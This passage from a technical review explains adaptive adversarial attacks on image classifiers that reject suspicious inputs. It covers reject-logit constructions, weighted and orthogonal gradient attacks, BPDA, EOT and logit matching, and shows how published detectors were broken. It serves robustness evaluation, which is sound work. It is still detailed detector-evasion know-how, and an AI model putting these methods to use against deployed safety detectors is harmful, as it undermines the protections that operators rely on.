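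Accuracy also misses a harm that both papers describe. If an attacker sends an easy image to an expert who labels it correctly, accuracy doesn't change, but someone has paid for an unnecessary consultation. The one-stage paper includes a fixed fee for each expert in a separate loss, but a fixed fee can't represent overload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when experts have limited capacity, the cost of deferring depends on the current state of the system. The photo service from the opening section refuses about 500 clean photographs a day, so if its staff can check 600, it has room for 100 forced refusals. Each one after that delays a genuine case. An attacker who only wants to fill the queue may not need small perturbations, since blurred or meaningless images could fill it too. The perturbation budget matters when the attacker is altering someone else's input, such as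 a road sign.

### The trade-off with clean performance

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove for two-class problems that enlarging the rejection region lowers the adversarial error but raises the nominal error. The *nominal error* is the share of clean inputs that the system misclassifies or rejects. The *adversarial error* is the share of perturbed inputs that it accepts and misclassifies, so rejecting a perturbed input does not count as an error.

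The proof depends only on the inputs in the added region. The system now rejects clean inputs there that it used to classify correctly, which raises the nominal error, and perturbed inputs that it used to misclassify, which lowers the adversarial error. On MNIST, with four classifiers and a budget of 0.3, the two errors moved in opposite directions as Al Makdah and colleagues raised the required confidence from 50% to 100%.

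The theorem assumes that the boundary between the classes stays fixed, that the new region contains all of the old one, and that the distribution of perturbed inputs doesn't change in response. Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that robustness can improve only if nominal performance gets worse. That goes further than the theorem, which doesn't compare regions in different places. In their numerical example, a well-placed region had a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one with the same nominal error, so replacing a badly placed region with a better one could improve both robustness and nominal performance.

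The last assumption favours the defender. An attacker who knows about the larger rejection region can look for inputs outside it that the classifier gets wrong, so the adversarial error may not fall at all, even though the classifier rejects more clean inputs. A larger region also gives an attacker who wants rejections more places to push an input into, and neither of the two errors measures this harm.

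## How an attack is aimed at the classifier and the rejection stage together

To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker needs a single image that the classifier mislabels and the rejection stage lets through. Many tests still use attacks that pursue only the wrong label. *VoteAlign*, for example, reports that its detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks, but those attacks targeted only the classifier, and the detector scored the images afterwards.

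An attack on the full pipeline searches for an input that raises or lowers a number called the objective. The objective must reflect both whether the classifier mislabels the input and whether the rejection stage accepts it. Researchers have built such objectives in several ways, and a poor choice can make a weak detector look strong.

### Why the second condition makes the search harder

Early attacks on bare models looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that produced a chosen wrong label $t$:

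$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

Here $f$ is the bare model. The difficulty lies in the constraint. The images that a neural network labels "cat" form a region with an irregular boundary, and no formula gives the nearest point inside it. Bryniarski and colleagues call this a non-linear constraint. The usual way round it is to drop the constraint and add a penalty to the objective instead. The attack that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 minimises

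$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$$

where $\ell$ is large while the image lacks the target label. The attacker has to find a good value for the constant $c$ by trial. If it is too small, the image keeps its old label, and if it is too large, the image ends up far from the original.

PGD avoids this problem by swapping the objective and the constraint:

$$\min_{x'} L(x',t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$$

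The loss $L(x',t)$ is low when the classifier outputs $t$, so a targeted attack lowers it. The untargeted attack in the opening section instead raises the loss for the true label. The remaining constraint is easy to satisfy; with an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker only has to clip each pixel value to the allowed range.

Adding a detector makes the attacker's constraints hard to enforce again. Let $g(x')$ be the rejection score minus the threshold, so that the system accepts an image when $g(x') \le 0$. The attacker now needs an image within the budget for which $f(x') = t$ and $g(x') \le 0$. Both conditions depend on the output of a complicated function, usually a neural network. The attacker can turn one condition into the objective, but the other remains a constraint. There is no simple way to clip an image so that it satisfies $g(x') \le 0$. The constructions below handle the remaining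 constraint in different ways.

### Against a confidence threshold

If the rejection stage uses only the classifier's confidence, the two conditions merge into one. Under the 70% rule from the opening section, for example, an image that gives a wrong class 70% or more has the wrong label and is also accepted. The attacker can therefore solve

$$\max_{k \neq y}\ \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} p_k(x')$$

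where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the true label. In practice, this means running PGD once for each wrong class and keeping the image with the highest confidence. With ten classes, that takes nine runs.

The ordinary untargeted loss is a worse choice because it depends only on the probability of the true class. A search that uses it might turn a photograph of a dog into an image to which the classifier assigns probabilities of 48% for "cat", 47% for "deer" and 1% for "dog". The loss is high and the label is wrong, but the system rejects the image.

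Attackers often work with logits instead of probabilities. Carlini and Wagner use the loss

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The inner part measures how far the target class trails its strongest rival, and $\kappa$ is the lead at which the loss stops falling.

An attacker who knows the threshold can work out a sufficient $\kappa$. With $C$ classes, a lead of $\kappa$ guarantees the target a probability of at least

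$$\frac{1}{1+(C-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

For two classes and a 70% rule, the required lead is 0.85, as in the dog-and-cat example. For ten classes, a lead of 3.05 is enough even if the other nine are tied, and a smaller lead is enough if most of them are far behind.

Carlini and Wagner prefer logits to probabilities because the constant $c$ is hard to set when the loss varies too much. A value that suits one part of the search is then far too large or too small for another. During a search, a probability can change by several orders of magnitude, while a logit usually changes by about one order of magnitude.

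### One function with a reject logit

Many detectors don't use the classifier's confidence, so raising it may not help. For a detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner join the two networks into a single function with one more output than there are classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_i(x) & \text{for } i \le C \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_j(x) & \text{for } i = C+1 \end{cases}$$

$D(x)$ is the detector's raw output, which is positive for images it would reject. The extra output acts as a logit for "reject". Suppose the largest class logit is 8. If the detector's output is 0.5, the reject logit is (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12, which is higher than every class logit. If the detector's output is −0.25, the reject logit is (1 − 0.25) × 8 = 6, so the class with logit 8 is the prediction.

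The attacker can now run an ordinary targeted attack on $G$ as if it were a classifier with an extra class. Any image that $G$ assigns to class $t$ meets both conditions. (The construction needs the largest class logit to be positive. If it isn't, the attacker can add the same constant to every class logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

The multiplication keeps the reject logit on the same scale as the class logits. If the scales were very different, the attacker would again have no usable $c$. Carlini and Wagner used this function to evade the detectors of Gong and of Metzen. The section on attacker knowledge gives the results.

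When the defence is a fixed processing step, the attacker doesn't need an extra output. One of the ten schemes from 2017 blurs each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Blurring undid 80% of the low-confidence attacks designed without accounting for it. But this averaging is the same operation as one more convolutional layer, a standard part of an image network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier as one network. The changes they needed to make to the images were no larger than for the undefended classifier.

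The combined function doesn't work against every detector. Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much its answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner built $G$ from that measure, the detector still caught 60% of their attacks. They traced the failure to the measure's scale, since it uses probabilities instead of logits, and succeeded only after designing a different loss. They concluded that the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

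### A weighted sum of two losses

The most common construction adds the detector's score to the classifier's loss:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(x',t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of evading the detector relative to changing the label. Any gradient-based search can use such an objective. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its detectors with four such searches, ranging from a single large step to 100 iterations with a shrinking step size, and each optimizes for a wrong label and a "clean" verdict together.

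Researchers choose the weight in different ways. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) write the attacker's goal as an unweighted sum of the two losses. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss, also without a weight. Its formula sums the loss over a batch of images but subtracts one statistic for the whole batch, so the balance between the two terms can depend on the batch size.

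Leaving out the weight is the same as setting $\lambda = 1$, which is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a designer multiplies a detector's score and its threshold by 100. The system makes the same decisions, but an attack with $\lambda = 1$ now gives the detector 100 times as much weight.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed weight of 0.1 in *GeoDetect*. Their detector protects models that match images with text, including CLIP and ALBEF. It measures where an image's internal representation lies relative to those of clean images. They tried several measures, including the average distance to the nearest clean neighbours and the LID statistic. The table shows some of the areas under the ROC curve on a set of captioned photographs. The last row is for an attack on ALBEF's joint representation of image and text.

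| Model | Detector's measure | Attack ignores the detector | Attack includes it, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional version) | Neighbour distance | 99.99% | 67.8% |
| ALBEF | Neighbour distance | 99.75% | 51.4% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | LID | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF, joint representation | LID | 74.3% | 89.8% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the detector remains robust. That is hard to reconcile with the second row, where it does little better than guessing, or with the third, where it tends to rate attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. In the last row, the attack that took the detector into account was *easier* to detect. This is odd because an attacker who knows about a detector can always ignore it, so knowing about it shouldn't make the best attack worse. The two tests used different numbers of reference images for ALBEF, which may explain part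 of the rise in detection. But the result also suggests that 0.1 was a poor weight for this model, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report no other weight for this attack.

### Attacking in two phases

Carlini and Wagner used a more careful version of the sum against Feinman's other detector, which estimates how typical an image's activations are of the chosen class. Writing $K(x')$ for that estimate, they minimised

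$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\ 0\big)$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. They ran the attack in two phases.

1. Ignore the detector and find an image that the classifier labels $t$. The detector will usually catch this image.
2. Start from that image and minimise the full objective, including $\ell_2$, until the detector accepts it.

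Splitting the search lets the attacker use one value of $c$ for changing the label and another for evading the detector. Because of the maximum with zero, making the image look more typical than the median training image does not improve the objective.

### Perturbation waste

Without such a cap, an attack can spend its budget on the wrong condition. Bryniarski and colleagues call this *perturbation waste*. Write the two conditions as $c_1(x') \le 0$ and $c_2(x') \le 0$. An image shows perturbation waste if, for some margin $\alpha > 0$,

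$$c_1(x') < -\alpha \quad \text{but} \quad c_2(x') > 0$$

For example, an attacker might use the whole budget to push the detector's score to 5 below the threshold, though just below would have been enough, while the classifier still correctly labels the image "dog". Or the classifier might output "cat" with 99.9% confidence while the detector rejects the image. In both cases, dividing the same budget more evenly might have fooled the classifier and passed the detector. A tester who doesn't check the two scores separately will record a failed attack and may credit the defence for it.

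A well-chosen $\lambda$ can prevent this, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that if the search reaches a good image, the attacker can then work out which values of $\lambda$ would have been acceptable there. Those values may not suit the rest of the search. Neural network losses are not convex (they don't form a simple bowl with one lowest point), so $\lambda$ has to work throughout the search.

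Suppose the first available step lowers the classifier loss by 0.1 and raises the detector score by 0.3. The weighted sum changes by $-0.1 + 0.3\lambda$, so the search takes the step only if $\lambda$ is below 1/3. Later, the image has the target label but the detector rejects it. The available step now lowers the detector score by 0.2 and raises the classifier loss by 0.1, so the search takes it only if $\lambda$ is above 1/2. If $\lambda$ is below 1/3, the search reaches the target label but the system still rejects the image. If $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the label never changes, and between the two values the search would take neither step. To take both, the attacker would have to change $\lambda$ partway through.

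In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how the conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the detector differs between clean and attacked images. One part of their detector tries to reconstruct earlier layers' activations from the last layer's, and gives a high score when the reconstruction is poor. They computed the cosine of the angle between the direction that best changes the label and the direction that best lowers this score. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

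On 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the median cosine was −0.03, so the two goals were almost unrelated. On 1,000 images that PGD had pushed to a wrong label, where the second phase of a two-phase attack would begin, the median was −0.76, and the directions conflicted on 99.8% of the images. These measurements don't track a joint attack step by step, but they are consistent with the argument that one weight may not suit the whole search. But for the other part of the detector, which measures how unstable the classifier's output is under small transformations of the image, the median cosine on attacked images was slightly positive, at 0.09.

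The simplest remedy is to try several weights and keep the best result for each image. Yun and colleagues ran the weighted-sum attack with three weights and a budget of 8/255. The table shows how often each attack failed, as a percentage of the images the classifier originally labelled correctly.

| Weight on the detector | 5% false positives | 25% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
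| 0.25 | 23.4% | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 51.2% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 44.5% | 68.5% |

The largest weight tested gave the strongest attack at every false positive rate. A larger one might have done better still, so a tester who gets this result should extend the range. At 5% false positives, the differences are too small to rank the weights with confidence, because the result for a weight of 1 had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points over five runs.

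The attack should also lower the score that the system compares with its threshold. Yun's detector combines its two parts into one score. At a 50% false positive rate, attacks on the combined score failed on 68.5% of images, compared with 72.1% and 73.1% for attacks on only one of the two parts.

### Working on one condition at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't need a weight. The first, *selective gradient descent*, never adds the two losses together. At each step, it follows a direction $d$ that comes from only one of the two gradients:

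$$d = (1-s)\,\nabla L(x',t) + s\,\nabla g(x')$$

The switch $s$ is 1 when the classifier's current answer is $t$ and 0 otherwise. When $s$ is 0, the next step lowers the classifier loss, and when $s$ is 1, it lowers the detector score. If a detector step changes the label from $t$ to something else, the following step lowers the classifier loss again. After each step, the attacker pulls the image back inside the budget.

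This rule stops the search from pushing the image further toward "cat" once the classifier answers "cat". If the attacker fixes the step length, it doesn't matter if one gradient is 100 times as large as the other, because no step combines the two. Once an image meets both conditions, the rule continues to lower the detector score, which helps the image survive a stricter threshold.

Lapid and colleagues describe an untargeted variant that switches each term on separately. The classifier's term is active while the label is correct, and the detector's term is active while the detector raises an alarm. When neither condition holds, both terms are active, and the variant is again the plain sum.

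Selective descent can still go back and forth. If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, each step towards a wrong label raises the detector score, and the next step, which lowers that score, partly restores the correct label. *Orthogonal gradient descent* is meant to prevent this by removing, before each step, the part of the chosen gradient that would affect the other condition.

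A two-pixel image is enough to show how this works. Let the gradient of the classifier loss be $a = (2, 1)$ and the gradient of the detector score be $b = (-2, 2)$. If the attacker subtracts $a$ from the image, the classifier loss changes by $-a \cdot a = -5$, which is what the attacker wants. But the detector score changes by $-a \cdot b = +2$, so the image becomes more suspicious. The orthogonal version first removes the component of $a$ that lies along $b$:

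$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b = (2,1) - \frac{-2}{8}(-2,2) = (1.5,\ 1.5)$$

Subtracting $a_\perp$ lowers the classifier loss by 4.5 and leaves the detector score unchanged, so the attacker gives up only a tenth of the progress on the label. Swapping the roles of the classifier and the detector in the same calculation gives the detector step.

| Step | Amount subtracted from the image | Change in classifier loss | Change in detector score |
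|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary | (2, 1) | −5 | +2 |
| Detector, ordinary | (−2, 2) | +2 | −8 |
| Classifier, orthogonal | (1.5, 1.5) | −4.5 | 0 |
| Detector, orthogonal | (−1.2, 2.4) | 0 | −7.2 |

Together, one ordinary step of each kind lowers the classifier loss by 3 and the detector score by 6, while one orthogonal step of each kind lowers them by 4.5 and 7.2.

These figures assume that the gradients stay constant over the whole step, which is roughly true only for small steps. The right angle may also no longer be exact if the attack uses only the sign of each entry, as PGD normally does under $L_\infty$, or clips the image to the budget.

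Orthogonal descent is closely related to the weighted sum. In the example, $a_\perp$ equals $a + 0.25\,b$, the gradient of a weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.25$. The method in effect calculates a new weight at every step, so no single weight has to suit the whole search.

However, the method makes less progress than an ordinary classifier step when the two gradients point in similar directions. If $b$ were $(2, 2)$, the ordinary step would lower the loss by 5 and the detector score by 6. The orthogonal step would be $(0.5, -0.5)$, which lowers the loss by only 0.5 and leaves the detector score unchanged. Selective descent takes the ordinary step in such cases.

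The formula printed in the 2021 paper doesn't match its description of the method. According to the text, the step should be at right angles to the *other* gradient, as above, but the printed formula subtracts the projection of $b$ onto $a$ instead of the projection of $a$ onto $b$. In the example, that gives $(2.8, 1.4)$, which is a longer step in the original direction and raises the detector score by 2.8. Lapid and colleagues print the same version. An easy check is that the entry-by-entry products of the adjusted gradient and the other gradient should add up to zero.

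### Four detectors attacked in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tried their two attacks on four detectors that had been published at well-regarded conferences and that nobody had yet broken. One of them, the honeypot defence, plants weaknesses in the classifier, as described in the section on counting attacks. The other three look for different signs of tampering.

- Dense-layer analysis feeds the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers into a second network, which decides whether the image is adversarial.
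- Sensitivity inconsistency detection compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that applies a wavelet transform. The idea is that an adversarial image lies near a sharply curved part of the boundary between classes, so a small shift of the boundary should change its label.
- The steganalysis detector borrows methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It looks at the differences between neighbouring pixels and checks whether they follow each other in unusual patterns.

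The table gives success rates at a false positive rate of 5% (SR@5). A budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 pixel levels out of 255, and 0.031 is about 8.

| Detector | Success in the original tests | Selective, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, budget 0.01 | Better attack, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
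| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

The attacks needed little computing power. On one graphics processor, they took a few minutes for the three detectors tested on CIFAR-10 and a few hours for the steganalysis detector, tested on ImageNet. The steganalysis detector could process only one image per second, so Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack on it. Each attack was targeted at a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any wrong label.

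The honeypot case shows how much the second condition matters. Bryniarski and colleagues first attacked the classifier with a single gradient step. This cut its accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector separated the attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 99.4%. With the same budget of 8/255, their own attacks got past the detector nearly every time.

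The evidence is strongest for the attacks on the honeypot defence and dense-layer analysis. Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' own code and trained models for both, and the designers confirmed the results after receiving the attacked images. They also had the original code and models for sensitivity inconsistency, but they rebuilt the steganalysis detector themselves and replaced its original decision rule, an ensemble of simple classifiers, with a small neural network. The 98.8% is therefore better evidence about the pixel statistics the detector relies on than about the complete published system.

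Neither selective nor orthogonal descent was always better. Selective descent did more than twice as well as orthogonal descent against dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget. When Bryniarski and colleagues set the threshold to reject half of all clean images, orthogonal descent did better against both the honeypot defence (93% success, compared with 50.5% for selective descent) and sensitivity inconsistency (76.6%, compared with 49.1%). A tester can run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

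The study doesn't show that these attacks are better than a well-tuned weighted sum. Its tables compare their success rates with those reported in the original papers, and some of the original rates came from weak tests. Dense-layer analysis was originally tested against five existing attacks, and the steganalysis detector against four. A weighted sum with a carefully chosen $\lambda$ might have broken some of the four detectors too.

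Yun and colleagues later ran both kinds of attack on their own detector, and the weighted sum succeeded more often. With a budget of 8/255 and 5% false positives, orthogonal descent failed on 33.7% of images, while the weighted sum failed on 20.7% to 23.4%, depending on the weight. At 50% false positives, orthogonal descent failed on 80.8% and the weighted sum on 68.5% to 74.8%. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because they designed the weighted-sum attack for their detector but took the procedure for the orthogonal attack from an earlier paper. Still, a tester who ran only the orthogonal attack would have overestimated the detector's robustness by at least ten percentage points at 5% false positives.

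Designers who do attempt an adaptive attack can also miss weaknesses in their defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences of various kinds whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Bryniarski and colleagues warn against using their method blindly. It avoided perturbation waste for the four detectors they studied, but they note that there are other ways to avoid it and that theirs may be wrong for a future defence. For example, the opening section described a detector that flags an input if it fails any of three tests. An attacker who treats each test separately has to meet four conditions, and a rule for two gradients doesn't determine which condition to work on next or which others to protect.

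## How to tell a robust defence from an attack that failed

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence, even when the attacker knows every part of the detector and writes an objective that covers the full pipeline. This happened to Carlini and Wagner in 2017 when they attacked a detector by Feinman and colleagues that relies on dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run.

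The detector runs an image through the network 30 times and adds up the variances of the class probabilities. Suppose half of the runs give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other half give 30% and 70%. Each probability has a variance of 0.09, so the total is 0.18. This is above the threshold of 0.02 used for handwritten digits, so the system rejects the image. The detector caught 75% of attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it.

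Carlini and Wagner's first attack used the reject-logit construction. The detector still caught 60% of the images because the variance depends on probabilities, which hardly change with the logits when the network is confident. With two classes, reducing a logit lead of 9.2 by one changes the probability by less than 0.0002, while reducing a lead of one to zero changes it by 0.23, so no single weight in the objective suits both situations.

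The second attack sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and minimised the ordinary logit loss averaged over all of them. It didn't use the variance, but the variance is small anyway if every version classifies the input as "cat" with high confidence. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector did raise the mean change from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where people still couldn't see the change. But a tester who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector catches 60% of fully informed attacks, when the true figure was 2% or less.

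### Steps that give no useful gradient

Gradient-based attacks use the gradient to estimate how a small change to each pixel affects the objective. Some rejection stages contain steps that hide this effect. For example, if a system rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels, a small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a general remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real step when computing the system's output, but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can return its input unchanged, because a rounded image is close to the original. Attacks that also used the substitute to compute the output were much less effective or failed.

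The steganalysis detector needed a more specific substitute. It rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often each pair of differences occurs, so its counts change only in whole steps. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with the sum of the differences divided by the value they round to. If three differences of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6 all count as 2, the true count is 3 and the substitute gives 7.1 / 2 = 3.55. This estimate is rough but changes smoothly with the pixels. (The printed formula divides by zero when differences round to zero, so the code presumably handles those separately.) They trained a second detector on the smooth counts and used its gradients to attack the original, with the near-total success reported in the previous section.

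A function can also have a gradient that points the wrong way. The gradient of the LID statistic shows how to move relative to the image's current nearest neighbours, but as the image moves, other examples become the nearest. LID's designers added the statistic to an attack's objective and reported a 0% success rate. *Obfuscated Gradients* traced the attack's failure to the search, which couldn't lower the LID term. The high-confidence attack from the opening section got past the detector without using that term.

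Sometimes it is easier to avoid the gradient altogether. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector by Hu and colleagues that applies two tests. It rejects an image if random noise changes the class probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. The second test catches images too far from a class boundary, so the attacker needs an image that withstands noise but lies close to a boundary. Hu and colleagues had tried to express this as a sum of four losses, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image and moved it in a straight line back towards the original. The line often contained an image that passed both tests. Checking 1,000 evenly spaced points sometimes missed it, so they switched to a binary search.

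### Randomness

If a system adds random noise or switches off random parts of a network, the gradient from one run reflects that run's random numbers. The standard remedy, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L(f_r(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x))$$

Averaging gradients over a defence's random choices can make an attack much stronger, even when the defence has no rejection stage. ME-Net, a defence that randomly masks parts of an image and reconstructs them, kept 35% accuracy against an attack that used BPDA alone. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over 40 masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

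Against a randomised defence, the attacker should draw new random numbers at every step. One such defence randomly resizes and pads images. Its original evaluation used an attack optimised against a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients* attributes this to overfitting, since the attack worked for those patterns but not for others. An attack that sampled from the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0%.

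Randomness also complicates the count of successes. *Obfuscated Gradients* sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, but a real attacker may need to succeed only once. If a system accepts an image under the wrong label in 10% of runs, someone who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. The tester should state which rule applies and how many submissions the attacker gets.

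### A detector that compares an image with noisy copies

The detector in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth et al., 2019) shows why averaging isn't enough if the objective is wrong. It assumes that noise disturbs adversarial images more than clean ones. For each class other than the predicted one, it compares the predicted class's logit lead over that class on the original image with the average lead on noisy copies. If noise shrinks any of these leads by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image.

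Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two parts of this score separately. If $m_i(x)$ is the predicted class's lead over rival class $i$ and $\delta$ is the noise, the score is

$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

An attack can therefore get caught because the lead on the image itself is too large or because the average lead on the noisy copies is too small. Some made-up numbers show how different attacks score:

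| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Attack that stops just past the boundary | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD, which keeps raising the lead | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Attack that imitates a clean image | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The detector catches the second image because noise pushes it back over the boundary, and the third because PGD has made the network far more confident than it is on clean images. Roth and colleagues had tested a version of PGD that averaged over noise. Averaging raises the lead on the noisy copies, but PGD's objective still rewards an extreme lead on the image itself, so the detector caught most of these attacks too. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

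Tramèr and colleagues used *logit matching*. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image with the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The resulting image gets the wrong label with normal confidence. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and requires more computation caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the logit-matching objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's rejection rate for clean images.

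Every part of this attack was already well known. The important step was to split the score in two and work out which part had caused each failed attack to be detected. The same attack would probably do worse against a classifier trained on attacked images, because it's hard to make such a classifier produce another class's logits with a small change. Tramèr and colleagues leave combining the defence with this kind of training as an exercise.

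### Losses that reward the wrong thing

Even a perfect search fails if the input that optimises the loss isn't a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. They found one in the tests of Yin and colleagues' defence, which has one detector per class. When the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector accepts or rejects it.

The designers' attack first changed the classifier's label, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier labels the image "cat", the cat detector scores −2, the deer detector scores −1, and the system accepts scores above zero. The attack targets the deer detector because its score is higher. Even if the attack raises that score to 5, the system still rejects the image because it checks only the cat detector when the label is "cat".

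Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing a target class in advance. They raised the target's logit until it led by a small margin, then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, where the detectors also choose the label, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

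Published results can show signs that an attack used a badly scaled loss. The two-test detector was originally tested using PGD with two different losses. At a budget of 0.1, one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%, whereas the usual difference is a few percentage points. That gap led Tramèr and colleagues to inspect the code, where they found that the attack used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so its steps shrank to almost nothing whenever the classifier was confident. The gradient of the weaker loss could range from about 1 down to $10^{-5}$ or less.

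### Several detectors at once

Several weak detectors might make a strong one when combined, because an attacker has more conditions to meet. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three detectors from the Carlini and Wagner study: Gong's, Metzen's, and Feinman's, which measures how typical an image's activations are. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

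The attacker can treat the three detectors as one by taking their highest score, $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$, and using it in the reject-logit construction. If the highest score is below the threshold, the others are too. On CIFAR-10, the mean $L_2$ distance rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, and people still couldn't see the changes.

He and colleagues suspected that images made to fool one detector often fool the others as well. They attacked each detector separately and tried the images on the other two:

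| Attack made for | Also fools Gong's | Also fools Metzen's | Also fools Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector therefore adds little to either of the others. Gong's and Metzen's detectors overlap less, so combining them may account for much of the extra distance. The experiment used only 100 randomly chosen images, minus those the classifier already got wrong.

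He and colleagues attacked a version of feature squeezing that uses two simplified copies of each image, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier on the reduced-colour copy required a mean distance of 0.945, but evading the complete detector required only 0.601. They conclude that the combination is no stronger than its best part. However, the two figures can't both be close to the true minimum. When an image evades the complete detector, the classifier gives nearly the same probabilities for the original and both simplified copies, so the image almost always fools the classifier on the reduced-colour copy too. Changes of about 0.6 should therefore have been enough for the first attack. That attack had no gradient through the colour reduction and relied on random restarts, so 0.945 is probably too high because the search was weak.

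### Signs that an attack has failed

The feature-squeezing figures show how a tester can detect a weak attack without knowing a better one, by looking for results that couldn't occur if the attack were working well. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five of them:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that can't see inside the system does better than one that can.
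- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs come from work on classifiers in general, and some need adjusting for systems that reject inputs. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can turn any photograph plain grey, and a classifier without a rejection stage then can't do better than guess. A system with a rejection stage may reject the grey image, but the attacker can also replace a photograph of a dog with a clean photograph of a cat that the system accepts. The success rate should therefore reach 100%, though perhaps only when the budget covers the full range of pixel values. LID's designers set no limit on the size of the change, so their 0% success rate was a sign of a failed attack rather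 than a robust defence.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend measuring robust accuracy across the whole range of budgets. For each image, they run a pool of attacks that search for the smallest successful change, then keep the smallest one found. Comparing a single attack with this combined result shows how much that attack missed. On 13 classifiers, their selected groups of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack in most cases. The method can't reveal a weakness that every attack in the pool misses. AutoAttack and the attacks in the pool also search only for wrong labels. To test a system with a rejection stage, each attack would have to search for the smallest change that makes the system accept a wrong answer.

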